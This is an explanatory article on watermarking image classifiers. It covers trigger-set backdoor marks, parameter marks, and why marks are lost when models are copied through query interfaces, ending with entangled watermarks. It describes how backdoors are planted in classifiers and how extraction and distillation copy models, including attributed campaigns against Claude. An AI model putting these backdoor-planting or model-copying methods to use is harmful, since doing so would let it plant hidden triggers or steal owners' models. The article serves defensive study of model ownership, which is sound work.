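# Watermarking classifiers and defending against model extraction with entangled watermarks

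## Classifiers, model extraction and ownership marks

Classifier watermarking lets the owner of a machine-learning model show that somebody else's model derives from it. The owner hides a secret mark in the model during training and later checks suspected copies for the same mark. Ordinary marks tend to vanish in model extraction, where someone makes a copy by training a new model from scratch on the original's answers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, proposed a mark designed to survive this by making the network recognise the mark with the same internal features that it needs for its ordinary work.

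### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, which are made of a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds others called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces every negative value with zero). The weights and biases together are the model's parameters. The values that a layer computes for an input are that layer's representation of the input. Two photographs can differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar representations if the network has learned to respond to something they share.

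The last layer produces one score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a clothing classifier gives a picture scores of 4 for "shirt", 2 for "coat" and 0 for "bag". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Training needs a measure of how wrong such an answer is, usually cross-entropy. For an example whose correct class is c, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_c, where p_c is the probability that the network gave to c. The loss is 0.14 if the picture shows a shirt and 2.14 if it shows a coat. Training works out how the loss would change with each parameter, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

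A deployed classifier can return its probabilities for all the classes, known as soft labels, or only the name of the most probable class, a hard label. For the picture above, the hard label is "shirt", while the soft label also includes some probability for "coat" and almost none for "bag". Someone who trains a second network on these answers can use soft labels directly by replacing the single correct class in the loss with the probabilities qₖ. The loss is then −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where pₖ are the second network's probabilities, and it is smallest when they equal the first network's.

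### Copying a model through its answers

Many owners keep their model's parameters on their own servers and sell access through a query interface that returns a label for each input a customer sends. In model extraction, an attacker collects inputs suited to the task, without needing to know their correct labels, and sends them to the owner's classifier, called the source model. The attacker then trains a new network on these inputs and the labels the source model returned. This extracted copy may have a different architecture from the source model and will have different parameter values, but it gives much the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

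An attacker can copy a very simple model with almost no training. A two-class logistic model, for example, computes a weighted sum w·x + b of the input's features and converts it to a probability p. Since log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b, every soft label gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and b. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the model exactly. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) described equation-solving attacks of this sort on models with a logistic output layer and a separate method for decision trees, and demonstrated extraction against two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. Deep networks do not reduce to a small set of linear equations, so the attacker trains a copy instead. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey and test of watermarking schemes, point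 to earlier work that copied models as large as the language model BERT with limited access to relevant data, at a fraction of the cost of training one.

An owner who wants to stop model extraction can most obviously filter the queries or degrade the answers. Filtering queries is difficult because, as Jia and colleagues note, attackers and honest customers may draw their inputs from the same distribution. Degrading the answers works better in principle. The owner can round the probabilities, return only hard labels, add noise, or occasionally return a random label. But honest customers receive the degraded answers too, and a customer who sends low-confidence cases to a human reviewer loses the confidence scores needed to identify them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* also reports that an attacker who sees only the top class can still retrain a copy, less effectively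 but well enough to be potentially harmful.

The same procedure, called distillation when applied to large language models, is now the subject of a commercial and diplomatic dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it attributed a further 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory that September, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and distillation a common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI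 firms* (2026). Distillation is not illegal, as a Reuters review notes in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, but the terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competitors.

These cases show that queries from a large extraction campaign can be distinguishable from normal use. Anthropic said that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The owner of a small image classifier would probably have less evidence of an attack. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. An attacker could spread these over a handful of accounts and have the source model label them all, using only queries that an ordinary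 customer might send.

### Evidence after the fact

A watermark lets a model's owner prove copying afterwards but does not block it, though it may deter people who know that the owner can prove it. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute with three parties: an accuser, who presents evidence that a suspect model derives from the accuser's source model; the holder of the suspect model; and a judge. The judge has to distinguish copies from independent models, which were trained for the same task without any use of the source model. Accuracy alone cannot settle the matter, because two good classifiers of the same objects will agree on most inputs whether or not either is a copy.

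The owner can put the mark in either of two places, the parameters or the behaviour. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, took the parameters, in what they believed to be the first attempt to watermark a neural network. Their mark is a string of bits, and the owner reads it from one convolutional layer, a kind of layer that applies a set of small filters across an image. The order of the filters has no significance, since anyone could shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match without changing the output. So the owner averages the filters, which gives the same list of numbers w₁, w₂, … in whatever order they come. The key is a secret matrix X with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each averaged weight by the matching entry of row j and adds up the products:

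bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

To write the message, the owner keeps the key fixed and adds a second term to the training loss, which penalises the network whenever one of these sums falls on the wrong side of zero. This has little effect on accuracy because a large network has many parameter settings that perform about equally well, and the extra term only has to steer training towards one that also encodes the message. On CIFAR-10, a network with a 256-bit mark had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% without it. When the mark was written into an already trained network, the error rose to 10.57% at the weakest setting that encoded every bit correctly.

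The mark was also durable, within limits. Uchida and colleagues fine-tuned the marked network, training it further without the extra term, and could still read every bit. All 256 bits also survived when they deleted the smallest 65% of the weights in the marked layer, and only two were wrong when they deleted 80%. But adding a second mark to the same layer corrupted about 31% of the first mark's bits in a preliminary test.

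All of those tests start from the marked weights, but someone extracting a model starts from fresh random parameters and gets only the source model's answers. The scheme works because the message has almost no effect on those answers, so training on them does not push the new network's weights to match the key. Reading the mark from such a copy should be no better than guessing each bit at random, and the copy may not even contain a layer of the right shape to read. When Uchida and colleagues applied a key to a network that had never carried the mark, 53% of the bits came out wrong. They did not test extraction itself, though they showed that an owner can write a mark while training a network on its own soft labels. That network kept its old weights and the extra loss term was active, so the result doesn't show whether a mark would survive in a stranger's copy.

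Reading parameters is also hard in practice because it requires white-box verification, in which the owner or the judge can inspect the inside of the suspect model. Someone who sells a stolen classifier through a query interface has no reason to allow that. Black-box verification needs only the answers to queries, and Liu and colleagues observe that the holder of the suspect model need not know about the test. Three of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested need white-box access.

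Black-box schemes put the mark in the model's behaviour, typically by training the source model to give unusual labels to a trigger set of secret inputs that only the owner knows. Fingerprints can also be tested by queries, but they rely on behaviour that a model already has. Extraction copies behaviour, so a black-box mark can carry over to the copy. Whether it does depends on whether the mark affects the answers to the attacker's queries, which the attacker chooses without knowing the secret inputs.

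### What a mark has to satisfy

The following requirements come from the list that Lukas and colleagues compiled.

| Requirement | What it demands | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The mark costs the source model little accuracy | Test accuracy with and without the mark |
| Robustness | Models derived from the source model keep the mark | Watermark success rate in modified and extracted copies |
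| Integrity | Independent models do not show the mark | Watermark success rate in models trained without the source model |
| Undetectability | Nobody without the secret key can efficiently find the mark | Attempts at detection by people who lack the key |
| Efficiency | Writing and reading the mark are affordable | Extra training time; work needed for a test |

The watermark success rate is the share of trigger-set inputs to which a model gives the owner's chosen label or, for a multi-bit message, the share of bits that match. A suspect model counts as derived from the source model if its rate reaches a decision threshold. Lukas and colleagues also list capacity, the length of the message a mark can hold. Capacity matters to an owner who wants to know which of several customers leaked the model. Many behavioural marks are "zero-bit", meaning they show only that a mark is present.

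Research papers tend to lead with robustness, but robustness is useless without integrity. Lukas and colleagues define a watermark as robust if the reading procedure extracts nearly the same result from the marked source model and from any model that an attacker derives from it. A procedure that always returns "marked" meets this definition perfectly, but it also returns "marked" for every independent model. Only integrity rules it out, by requiring that the result for an unmarked model differ from the result for the marked one.

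The 2017 list by Uchida and colleagues had no such requirement. The omission is fairly harmless for a long message read from parameters, provided that the owner fixed the key beforehand, because an unrelated network will get about half the bits wrong and has practically no chance of matching all 256. A zero-bit behavioural mark has no comparable margin of safety, because an independent model may give the owner's chosen label to some of the secret inputs by accident, or because those inputs look a little like the chosen class.

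A suspect model's success rate must be compared with the rate for independent models. Suppose independent models give the chosen label to about 5 of 100 secret inputs. If a suspect model gives it to 40, that is very hard to explain as coincidence, even though the mark failed on the other 60. If independent models already reach 35, the same 40 is weak evidence. Moving the decision threshold doesn't solve the problem of a small gap, because a lower threshold catches more copies but also flags more independent models, while a higher one flags fewer independent models but misses more copies.

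## Marking a classifier with a secret trigger set

A trigger set separates copies from independent models well if independent models are unlikely to output its labels. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues chose the labels at random and trained the source model to output them, using a technique that security researchers had studied as an attack.

That technique is the backdoor, a response, planted in a model during training, that only certain inputs trigger. According to CIO Dive, researchers at New York University showed in 2017 that a yellow sticky note on a stop sign could make a backdoored classifier label it as a different traffic sign. The backdoor could persist even after the model was retrained for another task. This persistence makes a malicious backdoor dangerous, but it helps an owner who uses a backdoor to mark a model, because a thief may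 well alter a stolen model before using it.

### Room for a second task

Baum (2018), in *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property*, uses a toy case to explain why a network can hold such a response without losing accuracy on its task. Suppose a network has to learn a function that is zero everywhere except near the centre of its range, where all the expected inputs lie. The owner instead trains it on a version that differs only far from the centre. Users who send expected inputs see no loss of accuracy, and they would have to test a very large number of inputs to find the difference. A network can learn the altered function because its capacity often exceeds the difficulty of its task, as Li, Wang and Barni observe in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021). The same excess capacity allows a network to carry the message of Uchida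 and colleagues in its weights.

To plant the backdoor, the owner mixes the trigger images with the ordinary training images. If a training step fits a trigger image at the expense of the ordinary images, the loss on the ordinary images rises and later steps reduce it. Training therefore tends towards parameters that fit both groups. Random labels follow no rule the network could learn from the images, so it has to memorise each image-label pair separately.

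### Generating a key, marking and verifying

The owner must be able to prove that the trigger set existed before the dispute. Otherwise a false accuser could query somebody else's model, write down its odd answers and present them as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues solve this with commitments. A commitment is a string that the owner computes from a secret x and a random string r and then publishes. It is *hiding*, meaning that nobody can learn x from it, and *binding*, meaning that the owner cannot later pass off a different secret as the original. To open the commitment, the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can repeat the computation to check them. Without the random string, anyone could discover a committed label by computing the commitment for each of ten classes and seeing which one matched.

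The scheme has three procedures. In key generation, the owner draws n trigger inputs, assigns each a wrong label, and commits to each input and each label separately. The inputs, the labels and the random strings used in the commitments form the secret marking key. The 2n commitments form the public verification key, which the owner publishes in advance, for example on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain.

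The owner marks the model by training it on the trigger set along with the ordinary data, either from scratch or starting from a model that already works.

Verification takes both keys and the suspect model, and the judge makes three checks:

1. Every label in the trigger set must really be wrong, since any good classifier would give the correct ones. An abstract image has no correct label, so any label passes.
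2. Every published commitment must open to the input or label that the owner now presents.
3. The suspect model must give the committed label to all but a share ε of the inputs, where ε is the error rate that the scheme tolerates in an accurate model. The decision threshold is therefore a watermark success rate of 1 − ε.

### What the security proof assumes

Adi and colleagues require that marking leave accuracy about the same, and they define three security properties. *Unforgeability* means that someone who has only the public verification key cannot use it to claim the model. *Non-trivial ownership* means that nobody can prepare a key in advance and use it to claim models they have never seen. *Unremovability* means that an attacker who knows the method and has the marked model and the public key cannot produce an equally accurate model that fails verification.

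Unforgeability follows from the commitments, because a forger would have to open them without knowing their contents. Non-trivial ownership takes more argument. Binding forces a false accuser to fix a trigger set before seeing the model. If the accuser picks ordinary photographs and gives them wrong labels, an accurate model will disagree with nearly all of them. The alternative is to pick out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those of the classifier's task, such as abstract images shown to a model of vehicles and animals. For these the proof assumes that the model's answer is in effect random, so that with |L| classes each label matches with probability 1/|L|. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials can stray from its expected value, then limits the chance of passing verification with |T| inputs:

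P(pass) ≤ exp(−2|T|(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²)

With 100 inputs, ten classes and a tolerance of 10%, the bound is below 10⁻⁵⁵. The assumption is reasonable if an honest owner draws the labels at random, but a dishonest accuser might not do so.

Baum points out that two attacks always remove a watermark: training a new model from scratch, and substituting an unrelated model that performs badly. Neither helps a thief, because the first takes as much work as honest training and the second destroys the accuracy. The definition of unremovability therefore limits the attacker's computing time and requires the resulting model to be accurate. To prove unremovability, Adi and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the backdoor is *persistent*. This means that any procedure that can strip the backdoor in a certain time and keep the model accurate must also be able to turn any model, however bad, into an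 accurate one in that time. Removing the mark would then be no quicker than training from scratch. From this assumption they prove that publishing the commitments gives the attacker no useful help. Whether real networks have persistent backdoors is an empirical question.

### Showing ownership without giving up the trigger set

Ordinary verification reveals the trigger set, and anyone who has seen it can retrain a copy to answer differently on those inputs. This matters little if a trusted judge keeps the set confidential. An owner who expects several public disputes could plant several trigger sets and reveal one each time, but planting too many reduces the model's accuracy.

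To allow an unlimited number of disputes, Adi and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge argument, a protocol in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. However, the first check in verification requires somebody to look at the trigger images and confirm that their labels are wrong, so the proposal reveals only a sample. The owner commits to 4n pairs of inputs and labels, and a cryptographic hash of the commitments selects about half of them to open for anyone to inspect. A hash function turns data into a string that looks random, so an owner cannot easily arrange for particular pairs to stay closed. A pair with a correct label has a one-in-two chance of staying closed, so an owner who included 20 such pairs would escape detection about once in a million attempts.

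The owner marks the model with only the unopened pairs. In a dispute, the owner proves in zero knowledge that these pairs match the commitments and that the suspect model assigns the committed labels to enough of the images. The opened pairs do not help an attacker guess the others, because the images are unrelated and the labels are random.

The public version gives a somewhat weaker guarantee, because the sample shows only that at least half of the unopened pairs are properly mislabelled. Starting with more pairs narrows the gap. A more serious practical limit is that both parties have to write out the suspect model's computation as a circuit, so the verifier needs the model itself and the protocol does not suit a model offered only through a query interface. Adi and colleagues also left an efficient zero-knowledge proof as an open problem, and their experiments test the mark without one.

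### How the mark fared in tests

The trigger set in the experiments consisted of 100 abstract images, each labeled with a randomly chosen class, such as "automobile". Adi and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and added two trigger images to every batch of training examples. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they used batches of 100, so each trigger image appeared about ten times as often as each ordinary one.

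They repeated the test on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in roughly 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy (%) | Watermark success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from scratch | 93.81 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01 | 1 |
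| CIFAR-100 | Marked from scratch | 73.67 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62 | 100 |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Marked from scratch | 66.51 | 100 |

The mark lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The unmarked models scored about as low on the trigger set as expected with random labels, so the gap between marked and unmarked models was close to the largest possible.

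To test whether the watermark could be removed, Adi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked CIFAR models in four ways. They updated either the last layer alone or every layer, and in each case they either kept the last layer's weights or first replaced them with random ones. They allowed the attacker as many training examples and as many passes through the data as the original training had used. Models marked from scratch kept roughly the same success rate under all four treatments. Models marked after training did worse, and on CIFAR-100 their success rate fell sharply when the attacker randomised the last layer and then updated the whole network.

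This difference helps an owner if a thief plants a second trigger set to claim the stolen model, because the thief has to add it after training, which makes it more fragile. Adi and colleagues added 100 new trigger images to an already marked model and then fine-tuned it. The original mark survived, but the success rate on the new images dropped significantly.

Retraining a marked model for a different task weakened the watermark more. When Adi and colleagues retrained the marked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models on the STL-10 image collection, the success rates fell to 72% and 62%. The rate for an ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 fell to 24%. Chance would give about 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively, so all three figures are strong evidence of copying. Yet all three models would fail the verification procedure at any reasonable ε, because it requires nearly every label to match. The new task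 also has its own classes, so Adi and colleagues had to put the original output layer back on the retrained network to measure these rates, which an owner who can only send queries cannot do.

### Logos, noise and unrelated images

A team at IBM worked on the same idea at about the same time. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger input. Four members of the team also describe them in a patent, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, with a classifier that should recognise cars and aeroplanes as the example:

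- In the *content* variant, the owner stamps a pattern, such as the word "TEST", on training photographs of cars and labels the results "airplane".
- In the *noise* variant, the owner adds random Gaussian noise to training photographs and gives these the "airplane" label.
- In the *unrelated* variant, the owner takes images from outside the task, such as a handwritten "1", and labels them "airplane".

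The owner then trains the network on these images together with the clean ones. A clean photograph of a car still gets the label "automobile".

These trigger inputs differ from the abstract images of Adi and colleagues mainly in that they all share a pattern and a label. The network can therefore learn a rule, and the owner can make new trigger inputs by stamping "TEST" on other photographs. Gu and colleagues explain that when the pattern is noise, a network that memorises it will respond only to the noise used in training, while one that generalises will respond to any noise from the same distribution.

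A shared label also changes how much evidence each matching answer provides. The patent assumes that an unmarked model will classify the trigger inputs at random, and it describes a single query as enough to detect a copy. One query is plausibly enough for the content variant, because an independent model should classify a car with a logo on it as "automobile". It is less reliable for unrelated images such as handwritten 1s, which look so alike that an independent model may well put most of them in the same class. If that class happened to be "airplane", a hundred matching answers would be little more evidence than one. Random labels avoid this problem because, with ten classes, a model that puts every trigger image in one class matches only about a tenth of the labels.

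The IBM team tested the three variants on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Marc Stoecklin, one of the researchers, called all three variants "100 percent effective" in VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*. The patent describes the marks as robust to fine-tuning, pruning (deleting small weights) and model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training inputs from the model.

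### Theft of parameters and theft of answers

The removal tests of Adi and colleagues, like those of Uchida and colleagues, start from the marked parameters. The network has already memorised the trigger pairs, and fine-tuning on ordinary images does little to erase them. None of the tests involves model extraction, in which the new network is not trained on the trigger set. IBM acknowledged this gap at the time, and VentureBeat reports that the method cannot protect against attackers who copy a model through its prediction interface.

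The security definition of Adi and colleagues does not cover extraction either. Lukas and colleagues note that it limits the attacker's running time, and training a fresh copy can take about as long as training the original. Extraction would then count as honest retraining, which the definition permits. But the definition also assumes the attacker has free access to correct labels. In practice labels can be expensive, and someone who extracts a model gets them from the owner's classifier.

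## Why an ordinary mark is lost when a model is extracted

An ordinary mark barely lowers the source model's accuracy because it changes the answers only for inputs that customers don't send. An attacker who sends ordinary inputs therefore never sees the changed answers. Jia and colleagues argue that earlier schemes failed because the source model learns the mark separately from its task, so a copy trained on task queries learns only the task.

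Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, had already measured this loss for three kinds of trigger: a stamped word, a fixed noise pattern and a set of abstract images. They gave the owner and the attacker separate halves of the training images, and the attacker needed only 20,000 to 30,000 queries. On MNIST, the watermark success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 8.5% and 9.6%, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes, while accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 8.1% for the word, 3.4% for the noise and 20% for the abstract images, while accuracy fell by up to 3.7 points. The attack reduced the attacker's need for labeled data but not for computing time, since training each CIFAR-10 copy took longer than training its source model, in one case 244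 minutes against 166.

### A network with two inputs

Jia and colleagues explain the loss with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and should output 1 if their sum exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, the owner also wants the network to output 1 whenever x₂ = −1, whatever x₁ is. This trigger is out-of-distribution because x₂ is never negative in the task's inputs.

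Between the inputs and the output is one hidden layer of three neurons, units that each compute a single value. Each neuron adds a bias to one of the inputs and applies R(z) = max(0, z). The output is a weighted sum of the three values, passed through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The sigmoid is above 0.5 exactly when z is positive, and the network then answers 1. The marked network is

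σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1)

On task inputs, no value inside an R is negative, so each R leaves its value unchanged. The sum is then x₁ + 2x₂ − (x₂ + 2) + 1 = x₁ + x₂ − 1. This is positive exactly when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, so the network classifies every task input correctly.

At x₂ = −1, the second neuron gives R(−1) = 0 and the third gives R(1) = 1. The sum is x₁ + 0 − 1 + 1 = x₁. Since σ(x₁) is above 0.5 for every x₁ above zero, the mark also works.

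The attacker now extracts a copy of the same shape, using queries from the task's range. Jia and colleagues obtained this network:

σ(0.96R(x₁) + 0.54R(x₂) + 0.54R(x₂) − 1)

On task inputs, the copy equals σ(0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1), which is very close to the original. But at x₂ = −1, both neurons that take x₂ as input give zero. That leaves 0.96x₁ − 1, whose largest value is −0.04, at x₁ = 1. The copy therefore gives 0 for every trigger input.

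| Input (x₁, x₂) | Marked network | Extracted copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), a task input | σ(0.40) = 0.60, answer 1 | σ(0.42) = 0.60, answer 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4), a task input | σ(−0.30) = 0.43, answer 0 | σ(−0.28) = 0.43, answer 0 |
| (0.5, −1), a trigger input | σ(0.50) = 0.62, answer 1 | σ(−0.52) = 0.37, answer 0 |
| (1, −1), a trigger input | σ(1.00) = 0.73, answer 1 | σ(−0.04) = 0.49, answer 0 |

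### Many networks fit the same answers

The third neuron of the marked network contributes to the task as well as to the mark, and yet the mark disappeared. The reason is that R(x₂ + 2) is always exactly 2 more than R(x₂) on task inputs. Weight can therefore move from one of these neurons to the other without any effect on the answers, provided that the constant at the end changes to compensate. If the third neuron has weight c, the network

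σ(R(x₁) + (1 − c)R(x₂) + cR(x₂ + 2) − 1 − 2c)

reduces to σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on task inputs for any value of c. The marked network is the case c = −1.

At x₂ = −1 the sum is x₁ − 1 − c, which does depend on c. With c = −1, the network gives the owner's label for every x₁ above zero. With c = −0.5, it gives that label only when x₁ exceeds 0.5, which is half the time if x₁ is uniformly distributed. With c = 0 or more, it never gives that label. All these networks return identical soft labels for every task input, so the marked network fits the attacker's training data no better than the others, however many queries the attacker sends.

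A mark may be more likely to survive extraction if the copy starts from the same initial parameters as the source model. Training on the source model's answers can then pull the copy towards the source model's parameters, according to theoretical work that *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) discusses. Someone with only query access would not normally know the initial parameters, though both parties might build on the same public network.

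A shared neuron therefore protects a mark only if the answers to the attacker's queries depend on the weights that produce the mark. In the two-input network, the soft label for a single query with x₂ between −2 and 0 would reveal c, because the sum for such an input is x₁ − 1 + cx₂. A copy that fitted this label would have the mark, but an attacker who wants to copy the task has no reason to send that query.

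### Which neurons respond to the trigger

Jia and colleagues trained a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST to see whether larger networks also learn the two tasks separately. As the trigger, they put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of some images and changed the labels of those images. They then recorded how often each neuron was active on ordinary digits and on digits with the square.

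Different neurons responded to the marked and unmarked digits, and fewer responded to the marked ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that fewer were needed because spotting a square is easier than telling digits apart. They found the same separation in a four-layer network with two convolutional layers, and concluded that ordinary training roughly divides a marked network into two sub-models, one for the task and one for the mark.

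This separation is more extreme than in the two-input example. A neuron that is nearly always inactive on ordinary digits contributes almost nothing to the answers an attacker collects, so training on those answers does little to produce a counterpart in the copy. The evidence is limited, since it consists of activation maps from small networks. The two-input network also shows that the mark could still have been lost if the same neurons had responded to both groups.

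### Further training compared with extraction

Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, studied classifiers in which the mark and the task must share the same stored values. A hyperdimensional classifier uses a fixed encoder to turn each input into a very long vector, 10,000 numbers in this study. It stores a vector of the same length, called a prototype, for each class and assigns an input to the class whose prototype is closest in direction to the input's vector.

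The simplest version builds each class's prototype by adding up the encoded training examples of that class. Two others, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, correct the prototypes whenever they misclassify a training example. They add a multiple of its encoding to the right prototype and subtract a multiple of it from the wrong one.

Poursiami and colleagues used 50 artificial inputs with random labels to mark all three versions and, for comparison, conventional neural networks. The models classified handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), recordings of spoken letters (ISOLET) and smartphone motion readings (UCI-HAR). To pass the stricter of two verification tests, a suspect model had to match enough labels that an unrelated model would do as well less than once in 1,000 trials. With ten classes, that meant matching 14 of the 50 labels, whereas Adi and colleagues require nearly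 all of them to match.

The attacker had a fifth of the original training set, none of which the owner had used. In one attack, the attacker had the marked model itself and trained it further on this data with correct labels. In the other, the attacker used the same inputs to extract the model with hard labels. The table gives the average number of matches over three runs.

| Task | Matches needed | Expected by chance | Neural network, trained further | Neural network, extracted | AdaptHD, trained further | AdaptHD, extracted |
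|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 4.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14 | 5.0 | 49.7 | 5.3 | 42.3 | 4.0 |
| ISOLET | 8 | 1.9 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 44.3 | 3.7 |
| UCI-HAR | 18 | 8.3 | 50.0 | 7.7 | 49.3 | 7.7 |

Across all four model types, four tasks and three runs, every extracted copy failed both the stricter watermark test and a looser one that an unrelated model would pass at most once in 100 trials. The copies were still useful, even though the attacker had less than a third as much data as the owner. Copies of the neural networks lost 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, and copies of the hyperdimensional classifiers lost 1.3 to 6.8. One of the sixteen combinations of model and task is weak evidence, because the simplest hyperdimensional classifier failed the stricter test on Fashion-MNIST in every run even before extraction.

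The same geometry explains why the mark survived further training but was lost in extraction. Poursiami and colleagues describe the encoded trigger inputs as nearly perpendicular to the encoded task inputs. Further training adds encoded task inputs to the prototypes and subtracts them, which hardly changes how similar a prototype is to an encoded trigger input. An extracted copy's prototypes are built only from encoded task inputs, so they have almost no component in the trigger's direction. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) proves a related result for linear models.

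Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, found that when fine-tuning had weakened a mark, they could often revive it by retraining the model on the owner's ordinary training images, without any trigger inputs. Some marks returned to a success rate of 100%. The same retraining did not revive the mark in extracted copies. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model can stay close to the marked parameters and move back towards them, whereas an extracted copy has learned parameters far from them.

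### When part of a mark gets through

Real marks sometimes affect answers to ordinary inputs, although the argument so far assumes they do not. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes how a marked model can assign a higher probability to the owner's chosen class when an ordinary input resembles the trigger. If the source model returns soft labels, this small increase enters the copy's training data. If it returns hard labels, the increase is lost unless it changes the top class.

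*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) marked classifiers with a stamped pattern and extracted them with 50,000 queries. With soft labels, the extracted models gave the mark's chosen label for 1.2% of stamped images on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on CIFAR-100. With hard labels, they never did on either dataset. Unmarked CIFAR-100 models never gave the chosen label, so a rate of 35% would still be strong evidence of copying. Another ordinary mark, made of out-of-distribution images that all had the same label, had a success rate of just over 50% on both datasets after extraction with soft labels.

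Part of an ordinary mark may also survive extraction with hard labels. Ngo and colleagues labelled 200 trigger inputs "airplane" and trained a ResNet-18 on them in the ordinary way. After extraction with hard labels, the mark's success rate was 0% for noise and 1.5% for stamped text, but 18% for unrelated pictures of house numbers. That 18% may be partly coincidence, since the pictures look alike and all have the same label. Giving the triggers random labels would probably also make leakage less likely, because a slight general shift towards one class cannot reproduce them.

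The choice of queries can matter even more than the type of label. Mei and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no real images, because a second network generates artificial queries while the copy trains. On CIFAR-10, the stamped mark survived this attack at a rate of about 85%, probably because artificial queries fall outside the task and include inputs where the mark affects the answers, like a query with a negative x₂ in the two-input network.

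An owner cannot rely on this effect. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021), the trigger pattern reconstructed from a copy made without real data no longer matched the owner's. The attack that Mei and colleagues tested also took 20 million queries, 400 times as many as extraction with real images, so an attacker with suitable real images would have little reason to use it.

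## How an entangled watermark is built

An ordinary mark is lost in extraction because the network can learn it separately from the task. Jia and colleagues' Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE) changes the training to make this separation difficult. The owner picks one of the task's classes as the target class and trains the network to assign every trigger-set input to it. The training also gives these inputs nearly the same representations as ordinary members of the target class, so that the same features lead to the target label in both cases. A copy needs such features to recognise the target class, so Jia and colleagues argue that removing the mark also reduces accuracy on the task.

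Labels alone do not produce this overlap. A hidden layer can put the trigger-set inputs and the ordinary members of the target class in two distant clusters, and the last layer can still assign both clusters to that class. The cross-entropy loss can then be just as low as when the clusters overlap. EWE therefore adds a term to the training loss that depends on how mixed the two groups are.

### The soft nearest neighbour loss

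The soft nearest neighbour loss applies to any set of N points that belong to groups. In EWE, each point is the representation of one input at one layer, and the two groups are the trigger-set inputs and the ordinary members of the target class. For each point i, let

Aᵢ = the sum of exp(−d²/T) over the other points in i's own group

Bᵢ = the sum of exp(−d²/T) over all the other points

where d is the distance from point i and T is a positive number called the temperature. The loss is then

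SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(Aᵢ / Bᵢ)

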